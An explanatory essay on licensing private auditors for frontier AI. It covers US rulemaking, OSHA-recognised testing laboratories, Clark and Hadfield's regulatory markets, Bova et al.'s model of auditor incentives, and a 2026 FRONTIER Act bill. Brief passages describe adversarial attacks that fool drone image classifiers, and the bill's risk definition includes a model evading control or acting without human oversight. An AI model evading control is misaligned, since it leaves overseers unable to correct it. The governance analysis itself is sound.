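# Certified Private Auditors and the Speed of AI Regulation

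## How governments make technical rules and how they delegate certification

Under certified private auditing, the state sets a safety goal, licenses private bodies to assess whether companies meet it, and relies on their findings. Governments already use versions of it for toys, medical devices, electrical equipment and aircraft. Some scholars and legislators want to extend it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of their argument is about speed, since developers release new frontier models every few months while an agency can spend years on one binding technical rule. US laws and bills call the licensed body an independent verification organization.

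Governments usually regulate a technology through rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute into detailed binding rules. Private auditing is a form of delegated certification, in which the state authorises a private body to make findings that the regulator relies on. Both methods long predate AI, and US law applies both to ordinary office water coolers, for example.

### From statute to enforceable rule

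In 1970 the US Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to comply with federal safety standards. Congress left technical details, such as how to insulate the wiring of a water cooler, to a regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, perhaps the most important reason for such delegation is that agencies have the technical expertise. The resulting rules bind people and courts as firmly as a statute would. This gives unelected officials a lot of power, which Congress has limited by requiring them to follow set procedures, mainly through the Administrative Procedure Act. Garvey (2017) notes in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* that the vast majority of rules go through the Act's notice-and-comment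 process.

Agency staff begin by drafting a proposed rule, and they can publish an advance notice to collect suggestions before they settle on a text. According to the Federal Register's *The Rulemaking Process* (2013), some agencies also invite members of interested groups to negotiate the terms, and may then base the proposal on what those groups agree on.

If the draft counts as "significant", it goes to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks that it fits the President's policies and asks other agencies for their views. For a rule with large economic effects, the agency must also supply a cost-benefit analysis and show that the benefits justify the costs. This review happens twice, once before the proposal is published and again before the final rule is (Dudley, 2021, *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process*). Presidents can add other requirements. Under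 President Trump's "ten-for-one" policy, an agency that wants a new rule must identify ten old ones to repeal.

The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice gives the subject or terms of the rule and the legal authority for it. Anyone may comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the proposal. It publishes the final rule with a short statement of basis and purpose and its answers to the comments. With certain exceptions, the rule cannot take effect for another 30 days. The two waiting periods add up to about two months, and any additional time goes into drafting, analysis, review and answering comments.

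After an agency publishes a rule, people harmed by it can usually sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, infringed a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Courts can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. Congress can overturn the rule by joint resolution or withhold the money to enforce it. Enforcement can begin with an inspection. If an OSHA inspector visits a workplace and finds equipment that breaks the rule, OSHA can cite and penalise the employer.

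Agencies also have quicker instruments:

- Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law or statement of its policy. It skips notice and comment, but OSHA notes in letters such as *Certification of manufactured products intended for use in the workplace* (2004) that its interpretations "cannot create additional employer obligations".
- An interim final rule binds first and the agency collects comments afterwards, which it may do only where the ordinary procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".
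- Incorporation by reference turns a private organisation's technical standard into law by citing it in a rule.

Federal policy favours private consensus standards, and *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012), by the Administrative Conference of the United States, presents incorporation as a way for agencies to carry out that policy. (The Conference is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.) Incorporation spares the agency the technical drafting, but it also fixes the text. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the standards that OSHA incorporates bind "as they exist on the date of the approval". If the standards organisation later publishes a better edition, the old one remains the law until OSHA acts again.

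The European Union plans for private standards when it writes its laws. A regulation or directive sets "essential requirements", which fix the level of protection but not the engineering, and standards organisations then write harmonised standards with the technical solutions. Manufacturers can use other methods, as DG GROW (2024), the European Commission's department for industry, points out, but those who follow a harmonised standard gain a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat the product as meeting the essential requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption depends on the EU publishing the standard's reference in its Official Journal, as Bitkom, the German industry association, insisted in *Revision of the Blue Guide* (2020). A late standard can therefore leave manufacturers with a binding law and no easy way to show that they comply. The last step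 before sale is conformity assessment. Manufacturers of many products do it themselves, but riskier products need a notified body, a private certifier that a member state designates. Public authorities check goods once they are on the market.

### The chain of delegation

In delegated certification, the legislature sets the goal, and the regulator, or an accreditor it trusts, approves a certifier outside the government. The certifier examines the company or its product. The regulator, which keeps the power to impose sanctions, acts on the finding.

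*Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) distinguishes two practices that often appear together: the incorporation of private standards, where a private body supplies the content of the rule, and third-party verification, where a private inspector checks whether companies comply. It also lists public endorsement of an industry's self-regulation as an option. McAllister studied eight verification programmes at six US agencies, and her work formed the basis of the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), which recommends when and how federal agencies should use such programmes. The Conference attributes their growth partly to agencies having to oversee more and more firms and products without a matching increase in resources.

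The water cooler illustrates every link in this chain. Congress wanted safe workplaces, so OSHA required employers to use only "approved" equipment for many kinds of electrical equipment. OSHA does not test coolers itself, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* direct inventors who want approval for a new product to private laboratories. OSHA's regulations once named particular laboratories. *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988) replaced those names with a definition of what a laboratory must be able to do, so that any competent organisation could apply.

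OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* lists the conditions for recognition as a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL). A laboratory must be able to run the tests, carry out follow-up inspections of actual production, have fair procedures for complaints, and be completely independent of the manufacturers and the employers who use the equipment. OSHA staff review the application and generally visit the site. OSHA then publishes a preliminary finding, takes comments for 30 days, and announces its decision. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the test standards and locations that OSHA has listed.

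OSHA leaves the next steps to the manufacturer and the laboratory. The cooler's manufacturer gets quotations from laboratories, then chooses one and pays it. The laboratory tests the cooler against a safety standard that a private standards organisation wrote, inspects production at the factory, and allows the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on the product. An OSHA inspector who later visits the office can look for the mark, and OSHA can cite the employer if it is missing. OSHA cannot act against the manufacturer, because its authority extends only to employers, but a manufacturer that sells mostly to employers has enough reason to get the mark.

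The laboratory never exercises public power. The Conference observes that agencies "generally cannot or do not delegate their regulatory authority" in these programmes; they hand over technical tasks and remain responsible for the result. The Conference therefore treats oversight as a duty, and suggests that an agency audit some assessments every year, or buy certified products off the shelf and test them. OSHA audits its laboratories regularly.

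Setting up the chain is slow. OSHA needed a rulemaking to create its programme, each new laboratory goes through public comment, and the Conference tells agencies to weigh the delay of establishing a programme before they choose one. Once the chain exists, it can absorb a good deal of technical change without a new rule. The eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, the current text of OSHA's regulation, lets a laboratory adopt the revised edition of many private standards without informing OSHA. If the laboratory changes a test standard itself, it must notify OSHA, certify that the new version is at least as effective and send supporting data, and OSHA can refuse a version that is not "substantially equivalent" in safety. An incorporated standard, by contrast, stays as it was on the date of approval. This difference supports the speed argument about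 as well as anything in the cooler example, but it depends on a standards organisation that keeps its standards up to date.

### What exactly the certifier finds

Accreditation is a finding that an examiner, such as a laboratory, is competent and independent enough to do the work, while certification is a finding about the thing examined. OSHA's recognition of a laboratory is effectively accreditation, though OSHA does not call it that. OSHA says that recognizing a laboratory does not mean endorsing the equipment it certifies.

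Who signs the certificate varies by product. For workplace equipment, it is the laboratory. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates toys, and its *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* tells small firms that an accredited laboratory does the testing but the firm certifies its own product based on passing results. The CE mark on European goods is a declaration by the manufacturer, which may make it without an outside examiner. "Certified" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on who did the certifying and who vouched for them.

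The difference between a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment matters even more for AI. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what the law, a standard or its own safety framework requires. An auditor doing an adequacy assessment judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework requires. A cooler can pass every test in the standard and still give someone an electric shock if the committee that wrote the standard overlooked a fault.

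OSHA's regulation largely separates judging whether a standard is safe enough from testing whether equipment meets it. The laboratory tests for "conformance with appropriate test standards". The standards organisations mostly decide whether a standard provides "an adequate level of safety", and if a laboratory wants to use a standard outside the accepted categories, the Assistant Secretary of Labor in charge of OSHA must first judge its adequacy. The laboratory therefore seldom has to make that judgement itself; the main exception is when it revises a test standard. For equipment of a kind that no laboratory certifies, the regulation relies on inspection by another public authority. For custom-made equipment, it accepts the manufacturer's own determination of safety, backed by test data that the employer must keep for OSHA to see.

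An AI auditor may not have a settled standard to test against, as the cooler laboratory does. If a developer writes its own safety framework and the auditor checks only that the developer followed it, nobody has assessed whether the framework was strict enough. A licensing scheme has to specify whether the auditor or the state makes that judgement.

### What a private finding is worth in law

The law can give a certifier's finding anything from no weight at all to a veto over sales.

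A certifier's finding carries the least legal weight when it only provides information. For example, OSHA's approval requirements cover 39 types of product. A laboratory's mark on any other product may reassure a buyer, but no duty under OSHA's approval rules depends on it.

A finding can also serve as evidence in court. Suppose the cooler injures an office worker, who sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer presents the certificate to show that it took care, the worker calls an expert who faults the test, and the court weighs the two. Outside court, OSHA similarly says that users can generally rely on the mark as evidence that a product meets the approval requirements.

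A presumption of compliance is stronger because it shifts the burden of proof, so the company counts as compliant until someone proves that it is not. In the EU, manufacturers earn the presumption by following a harmonised standard, but a legislature could also attach one to an auditor's certificate. Where proof is hard to get, this would be a large concession because unresolved doubts would favour the company.

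Governments give certification the most weight when they make it a condition of sale. According to the CPSC, every children's product subject to a federal safety requirement must be tested by a laboratory the agency has accepted and must come with a certificate. For many general-use products, the manufacturer's own reasonable testing programme is enough. The mark on the water cooler is similar, but it is a condition of use at work rather than of sale. OSHA warns that an employer who relies on an invalid mark is in violation of the standard, even if the employer acted in good faith.

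The Conference, which does not rank programmes by legal weight, advises agencies to match the rigour of a programme to the harm that non-compliance could do. Where the risks are high, it recommends demanding rules on who can become accredited, how companies choose their assessors, which tests assessors must perform and what they must report. For example, companies might have to change assessor after a set number of assessments.

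Making certification a condition of sale also gives the regulator strong leverage over the certifier. On 15 January 2026 the CPSC withdrew the accreditation of four laboratories in China (CPSC, 2026). It had found that they issued unreliable or falsified reports, concealed that international authorities had already withdrawn their accreditation, or certified products that later failed independent tests. Companies that relied on their reports had to get new tests and certificates from properly accredited laboratories (*CPSC withdraws accreditation of four consumer product testing laboratories in China*, 2026). They had many to choose from, since the CPSC accepts more than 600 laboratories worldwide (*Third Party Testing*). A regulator with only a handful of competent auditors to license would find it much harder to revoke one's license.

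## The case for licensing private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, developed one version of private auditing in detail. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a "regulatory market" in which governments would make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators that hold government licences and compete for clients. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) restated the proposal and disclosed that Hadfield was advising OpenAI on policy at the time, so both authors had ties to companies that the scheme would regulate.

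Hadfield and Clark's argument starts from two deficits. Governments have a technical deficit because they lack the expertise to turn public demands into precise requirements for AI. Companies and industry standards bodies have the expertise, but they have a democratic deficit because voters cannot hold them to account. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to choose the goals and private specialists to find the methods.

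### How a regulatory market works

The scheme has five steps:

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. Private organisations, for-profit or non-profit, apply for licences. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes. The government licenses several in each field so that they compete.
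3. The government requires every company in the field to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. Companies can choose their regulator and switch to another, but they can't go without one.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations.
5. The government checks the results. In banking, for example, it could audit a random sample of transactions from one regulator's clients to see how much money-laundering got through. It can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails, or attach conditions to it.

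These private regulators would have much more power than OSHA's testing laboratories, because they would write their own requirements and could collect fines if the government authorised it. Clark and Hadfield imagine one that reads the data from its clients' self-driving cars, uses machine learning to spot risky behaviour, and perhaps modifies the cars' algorithms. Many later proposals for AI auditors are more modest, but in them the state still licenses the overseer and judges it by results.

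### The drone example

Clark and Hadfield illustrate the scheme with commercial drones that use deep learning, a kind of AI that learns from large amounts of data. Such systems are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input to cause an error. In one demonstration, researchers slightly altered a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with near certainty. An attacker may not need access to the model, and can sometimes succeed by changing objects in the drone's surroundings.

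The legislature would first choose an overseer, which could be a national aviation agency, a city or a new body. The law would authorise the overseer to set outcomes and license regulators, and would require drone companies to hire a licensed one. The outcome might be a limit on how often attacks succeed in deployment. Applicants would have to show that their methods could meet it, and the overseer might ask for case studies or make applicants compete in public contests. If cities did the licensing, San Francisco could accept a regulator that Los Angeles had already approved.

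The regulator would then have to make its clients' drones hard to fool. It could help clients use adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, or formal verification, which proves mathematically that certain changes to the input cannot alter the output. It could also keep a set of attacks hidden from its clients and test each model against those attacks before deployment.

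Adversarial training is expensive and can make a drone perform worse. A regulator that achieved the same robustness at lower cost, or with less loss of performance, would win clients. The overseer could protect this competition by capping each regulator's market share and by requiring regulators to hand over a client's test sets and results when the client switches. The overseer could also attack the drones to check a regulator's claims, and withdraw the licence if too many attacks succeeded.

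The drone example makes the scheme look somewhat easier than it would be in general, because an attack on a drone either works or doesn't, and an overseer can try thousands of attacks without hurting anybody. Some feared outcomes of frontier AI, such as help with a biological weapon, might happen once or never, and withdrawing an auditor's licence afterwards would be too late. The government would have to judge auditors by indirect evidence, such as test results and procedures, and would then face the technical questions it had hoped to delegate. Even for drones, the technology was not ready in 2020. Researchers had published many defences against adversarial attacks and others had broken them, although Clark and Hadfield thought work on provable robustness looked promising.

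### The arguments for it

Clark and Hadfield argue that much of the knowledge about the risks of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. They hope that some of these companies' employees will leave to start private regulators, and suggest that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become such a start-up. Companies might also show a private firm data that they would withhold from a government, since contracts can limit how the firm uses it. In medical devices, Hadfield and Clark expect the scientists and compliance staff who already work with AI to be the first to notice where the old tests no longer fit.

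This seems right about where the knowledge is, but it is less clear that auditors can gain that knowledge and stay independent of the developers. If former employees of a developer found an auditing firm, they will know the developer's systems well, but they may also have friends, shares or future job offers there.

**Private bodies can pay for talent.** Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. Clark and Hadfield use this comparison to show how far private funding exceeds public funding. A private regulator can raise capital and pay technical salaries out of its fees without waiting for a legislature to approve a budget. Clark and Hadfield also argue that even if governments could hire top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentive and support to invent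 new regulatory tools. They offer little evidence for this claim, which matters because if pay were the only obstacle, a government could raise salaries or charge AI companies for public inspections.

**Methods can change without a new rule.** If somebody discovered a new way to fool drones, a conventional agency with a detailed rule might have to repeat notice and comment before requiring a defence. A private regulator could add the attack to its hidden test set the same week, while the government's limit on successful attacks stayed the same. OSHA's laboratories already have a little of this freedom when they adopt a revised edition of a standard.

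The time saved depends on how closely the government supervises changes to the tests. If every new test needed approval, much of the delay would return, but if none did, a private regulator could quietly weaken its tests. The government also has to set the required outcomes, and Clark and Hadfield expect it to do so through its ordinary bureaucratic processes. The scheme is therefore fastest where the goal stays the same while the technology changes. For a new kind of risk with no agreed outcome, private regulators would still have to wait for the government to set one.

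**Competition rewards better methods.** Private regulators that lose clients to more inventive rivals have a reason to invest in research, and rivals may report each other for cheating. In Clark and Hadfield's scheme, however, regulators compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they achieve public goals, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that all of them achieve those goals. The market therefore rewards cheaper ways of reaching the government's minimum. To get more safety than that, the government has to raise the minimum or offer a prize, such as a period of exclusive access to part of the market. If the government can't tell whether a regulator meets the minimum, the cheapest regulator may be cheapest because it is the most lax.

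Competition might also fail to appear. Clark and Hadfield's closest real example is legal services in England and Wales, where a 2007 law created a board to approve and oversee competing regulators of lawyers. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years, and they were more innovative and had more satisfied customers. But the regulators changed little. Most had grown out of the old professional bodies, and each regulated a particular professional title, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have had to retrain. Clark and Hadfield blame the system's design and think making it easier to switch regulators would have fixed the problem.

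A further difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that two or three frontier AI developers are too few to support a competitive market of regulators. This also weakens their argument that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, because with so few developers it might have as many auditors to watch as companies.

**Elected bodies still choose the goals.** Hadfield and Clark object to leaving AI policy to standards organisations, whose technical committees consist mostly of industry employees. They accept that engineers wrote the safety standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. There is no such agreement about discrimination. The International Organization for Standardization's 2021 document on bias in AI offers statistical measures of bias, but people disagree about which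 measure is fair, and courts usually settle such disputes with legal reasoning. In a regulatory market, a legislature could choose the measure, and private regulators would have to satisfy it.

Their own example shows that goals and methods are hard to separate. They imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, all meant to ensure that it treats demographic groups fairly. Three check whether the training data are representative, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one asks a jury-like panel to judge individual cases. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and companies choose a regulator based on where they want to operate. Governments would not have to agree on one global rule. Yet a system could pass the data check and fail the statistical test, so the choice of method partly decides what "fair" means. Elected governments would keep control only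 if their licensing officials understood this.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Hadfield and Clark would make oversight compulsory. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opted in. In return, those developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to pay compensation for harm) when customers misuse their models. Fathom, a US non-profit that promotes model legislation for independent verification organizations, also initially proposed legal protection in return for certification, as did an early version of California's SB 813.

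Licensing private auditors is attractive because a government need not force anyone to take part. A developer that fears large and unpredictable lawsuits has a reason to submit to an audit, and a certifier with a strict standard can still find clients if its certificate gives them enough protection in court. The government can also withdraw that protection when a developer stops complying.

However, a developer that expects few lawsuits gains little by joining a scheme that shields it from liability, even if its models are dangerous. And if every certificate brings the same protection, developers have a reason to choose the least demanding certifier. When that certifier makes a mistake, some injured people can no longer recover their losses. Such a scheme therefore requires more confidence in the auditors than one that leaves liability unchanged.

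### Would auditors invest in finding problems?

All these schemes assume that auditors will spend money on good methods. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to work out when that would be profitable. They published a revised version in a physics journal the following year (Bova et al., 2024). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better, to calculate which strategies prevail in the long run.

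The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, with a government that sets the auditors' rewards. Each auditor decides whether to invest in better tools and staff. A high-quality auditor, which makes this investment, loses 1 unit of profit and in the main results has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. A low-quality auditor breaks even and catches nobody. The government cannot tell them apart in advance, but each company knows which kind it faces before deciding how to behave.

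Companies race each other to develop a new AI capability. A company that skips safety work develops faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. If an auditor catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Each company is either always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it faces a high-quality auditor.

The interesting cases are those where society would be better off if companies were safe but the race pushes them to be unsafe. Bova and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%. Below that range, the model treats the extra speed as worth the risk, and above it, companies choose safety without any auditor. (Both versions of the paper print the inequalities behind these thresholds with the signs reversed, but their graphs and examples fit the direction given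 here.)

The government could pay every auditor a flat fee, or pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. A third option, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every auditor but take the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. The table gives an auditor's profit under each scheme, calculated from the model's formulas with a payment of 1.2 units. The first number in each cell is for a high-quality auditor and the second for a low-quality one.

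| Payment | Companies always safe | Companies always unsafe | Companies safe only under a high-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 / 0 | −0.28 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.57 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

A flat fee also fails, because both kinds of auditor receive it and the low-quality one still saves the cost of investing. The vigilant scheme works because of the threat of taking the money back.

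Bounties don't sustain good auditing, though they look efficient because the government pays only for results. Once an auditor invests in good tools, companies notice and behave safely, so the auditor has nobody to catch. It loses money and stops investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because an auditor that deters everyone collects no bounties.

The vigilant scheme pays auditors for deterrence. When companies adjust their behaviour to the auditor, a high-quality auditor keeps its fee because its clients are safe, while a low-quality auditor loses its fee because its clients misbehave. This is the only case in the table where investing in quality is profitable. If the low-quality auditor never catches anyone, the fee only has to exceed the cost of investing, which is 1 unit here. But if companies become safe regardless of who audits them, auditors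 save money by cutting quality, and unsafe behaviour can then return.

How far this supports private auditing is debatable. Bova et al. compare their auditors with a government regulator that detects unsafe companies equally well. The government reduces risk more, eliminating unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone. Private auditors do better overall because they tend to stop investing where they cannot deter companies, while the government keeps punishing companies there. In the model, society often prefers speed in those cases. This advantage depends on how much a disaster harms outsiders. If the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and Bova et al. say that higher payments and stricter detection become justifiable.

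The result also depends on several assumptions that may not hold for frontier AI:

- The government pays the incentive. In Hadfield and Clark's market the company pays its regulator, and Bova and colleagues themselves expect companies to pay more to regulators that they think will judge them favourably.
- Auditors and companies do not collude. If being first to market is valuable enough, a company could offer its auditor more than the government does.
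- There are many AI companies. When Bova et al. reduce the number from 50 to about 10, the benefits of paying auditors weaken, although reducing the number of auditors to about 10 makes no difference.
- Auditors are willing to take part, even though a single failure to detect something could cost them their income.

Above all, the government has to find out when an auditor missed something. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators because governments lack technical knowledge, yet the payment scheme that works in the model requires the government to be able to monitor AI companies independently. These positions are compatible if failures become visible later, for example through reported incidents, because it is easier to investigate an accident than to predict one. They are much harder to reconcile for dangers that stay hidden until they are catastrophic.

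### Which premises are empirical

That elected bodies should decide how much risk the public accepts is a value judgement, and many opponents of private auditing share it. Most of the other premises are claims about how institutions behave, and evidence from AI or older industries can test them:

- Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI, and a licensing scheme would be faster even after counting the time needed to set it up.
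- Private auditors can recruit people with the necessary skills, and a public agency could not do so on similar terms.
- Auditors can measure the risks of frontier AI well enough to distinguish acceptable safeguards from inadequate ones.
- Auditors remain honest when the companies they assess choose and pay them.
- Governments notice when auditors fail, and are willing to withdraw a licence even if few other auditors could take over the work.

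Several of the other premises depend on the one about measurement. A government that cannot measure safety cannot set a meaningful outcome, identify bad auditors or take back their fees. Competition would then push auditors towards lower prices and easier audits. Clark and Hadfield themselves warn that this could happen without strong oversight.

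## What US laws and bills hand to private auditors

In the second half of 2026, private auditing of AI moved from academic proposals into American legislation. A bill in Congress would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and make the largest developers hire one. California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and its governor then published a plan for mandatory oversight. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Of these, only the bill and the governor's plan would require developers to submit their safeguards to a licensed outsider, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

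### Which companies the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these texts. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and it has sponsors from both parties. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to run most of the scheme.

A company's duties would grow with its size:

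- Every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would publish a report on each new model. It would also have to tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. This class covers companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years.
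- A very large frontier developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The thresholds here are revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending over the same period.

Both size classes count the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so an AI lab with a rich parent company would qualify sooner than an independent one. Because a company has to cross both the revenue and the spending thresholds, a developer that had spent $30 billion but earned only $4 billion in three years would not need an IVO, however capable its model was. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is.

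The Under Secretary could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Raising them makes sense if computing becomes so cheap that harmless models exceed them. But better algorithms may let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, and then only Congress could bring that developer into the scheme.

### A compliance audit and an adequacy assessment

The bill uses both kinds of examination that the first section distinguished, and gives them to different auditors.

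In the annual compliance audit of a large developer, the auditor checks whether the developer "has substantially complied" with its own published framework, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must demonstrate competence but does not need a licence. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

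Developers would write their own frameworks, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for them and review those minimums every year. A compliance audit would therefore rest partly on a public standard, though how much that helps would depend on how specific the requirements are. The bill lists topics a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but doesn't set the thresholds.

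The IVO must carry out an adequacy assessment. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. The compliance auditor checks that the developer ran the tests, while the IVO must assess whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards would be strong enough if they found one. The IVO must also examine models the company uses only internally.

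The bill limits this work to catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An IVO would have no mandate to examine discrimination, for example.

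The IVO applies a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Applying this standard requires judgment as well as technical measurement. If an IVO estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model helps somebody kill 10,000 people, it would have to weigh ten expected deaths a year against benefits such as faster medical research. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model is acceptable, because one gives extra weight to avoiding disasters.

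Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to choose the goals, but the goal in the FRONTIER Act is so general that the IVOs would have to define it more precisely, unless the Under Secretary does so first. The Under Secretary could do this through the licensing rules, which must include minimum requirements for assessments. Those rules could specify how to compare benefits with risks, but the bill does not require them to.

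The Under Secretary would also examine each IVO's methods in advance. An applicant would have to submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and tests, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level. This would be very demanding for a new office, because it requires much of the expertise that government lacks and that private auditors were meant to supply. The Under Secretary could, however, appoint expert panels to advise on particular risks.

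### What would follow from an IVO's finding

An IVO would choose how often to report, but at least once every six months. The bill prescribes what happens next:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before the government sees the findings.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
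3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Models can change a lot in six months, so the bill also requires faster updates. An IVO must submit a supplemental report within seven days if new information convinces it that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The same applies if its earlier recommendations would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the government has become inaccurate. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to check whether an IVO's findings can be reproduced.

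The bill gives these findings limited legal force. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it fails to retain an IVO, withholds access or misses its reporting duties. But the bill does not require the IVO's approval before a model is released, or directly order the developer to adopt the IVO's recommendations. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could fill part of this gap. Until then, a developer could reply that it intends to do very little, receive an unfavourable opinion, file it on time and keep the model on sale.

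Unlike in Dean Ball's framework, a favourable finding brings the developer no protection from lawsuits.

The power to stop a model stays with the Secretary of Commerce. An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary may ignore a referral, and may act without one.

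An emergency order would start as a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided there was no time. It could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Courts could review a final order, but could block a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

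This follows the division of labour in the older federal programmes that the Administrative Conference of the United States studied. It makes sense for a decision as drastic as shutting down a commercial model. It also means the scheme can work quickly in an emergency only if the Secretary trusts the IVO's judgement or has staff who can check it within days.

### How an IVO could lose its licence

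The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of several grounds. Any accreditor would recognise two of them, a misleading plan and a loss of independence from the AI industry, but two others are more unusual.

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the acceptable level, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This penalty resembles the vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model, in which auditors lose their income if they miss unsafe behaviour. It matters more because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the licence is the main thing a careless IVO could lose. IVOs might protect themselves by recording every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports longer and the serious warnings harder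 to spot.

An IVO would also lose its licence if "evolution of technology" made its methods obsolete. This clause addresses the speed problem more directly than any other in the bill. An agency with an outdated rule has to write a new one, but an IVO with outdated tests would have to improve them or go out of business. The bill doesn't specify how freely an IVO could change its tests. An IVO must have a method for keeping pace, but it can also lose its licence for departing from its approved plan in a way that impairs its work. If the licensing rules required approval for each significant change, IVOs could still have to wait for the government before updating their tests.

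Revocation on either ground depends on the Under Secretary noticing the problem and on other IVOs being available to take over the work. The bill would make some provision for a shortage of IVOs by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the industry.

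### When the first assessment would arrive

The licensing scheme starts with rules that the Under Secretary has 180 days to issue. The bill requires all its regulations to follow the notice-and-comment section of the Administrative Procedure Act, but that section also contains the exception that allows interim final rules, which the Under Secretary might try to use to save time. In the same 180 days, the Under Secretary has to write two other sets of rules, on the minimum content of frameworks and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant.

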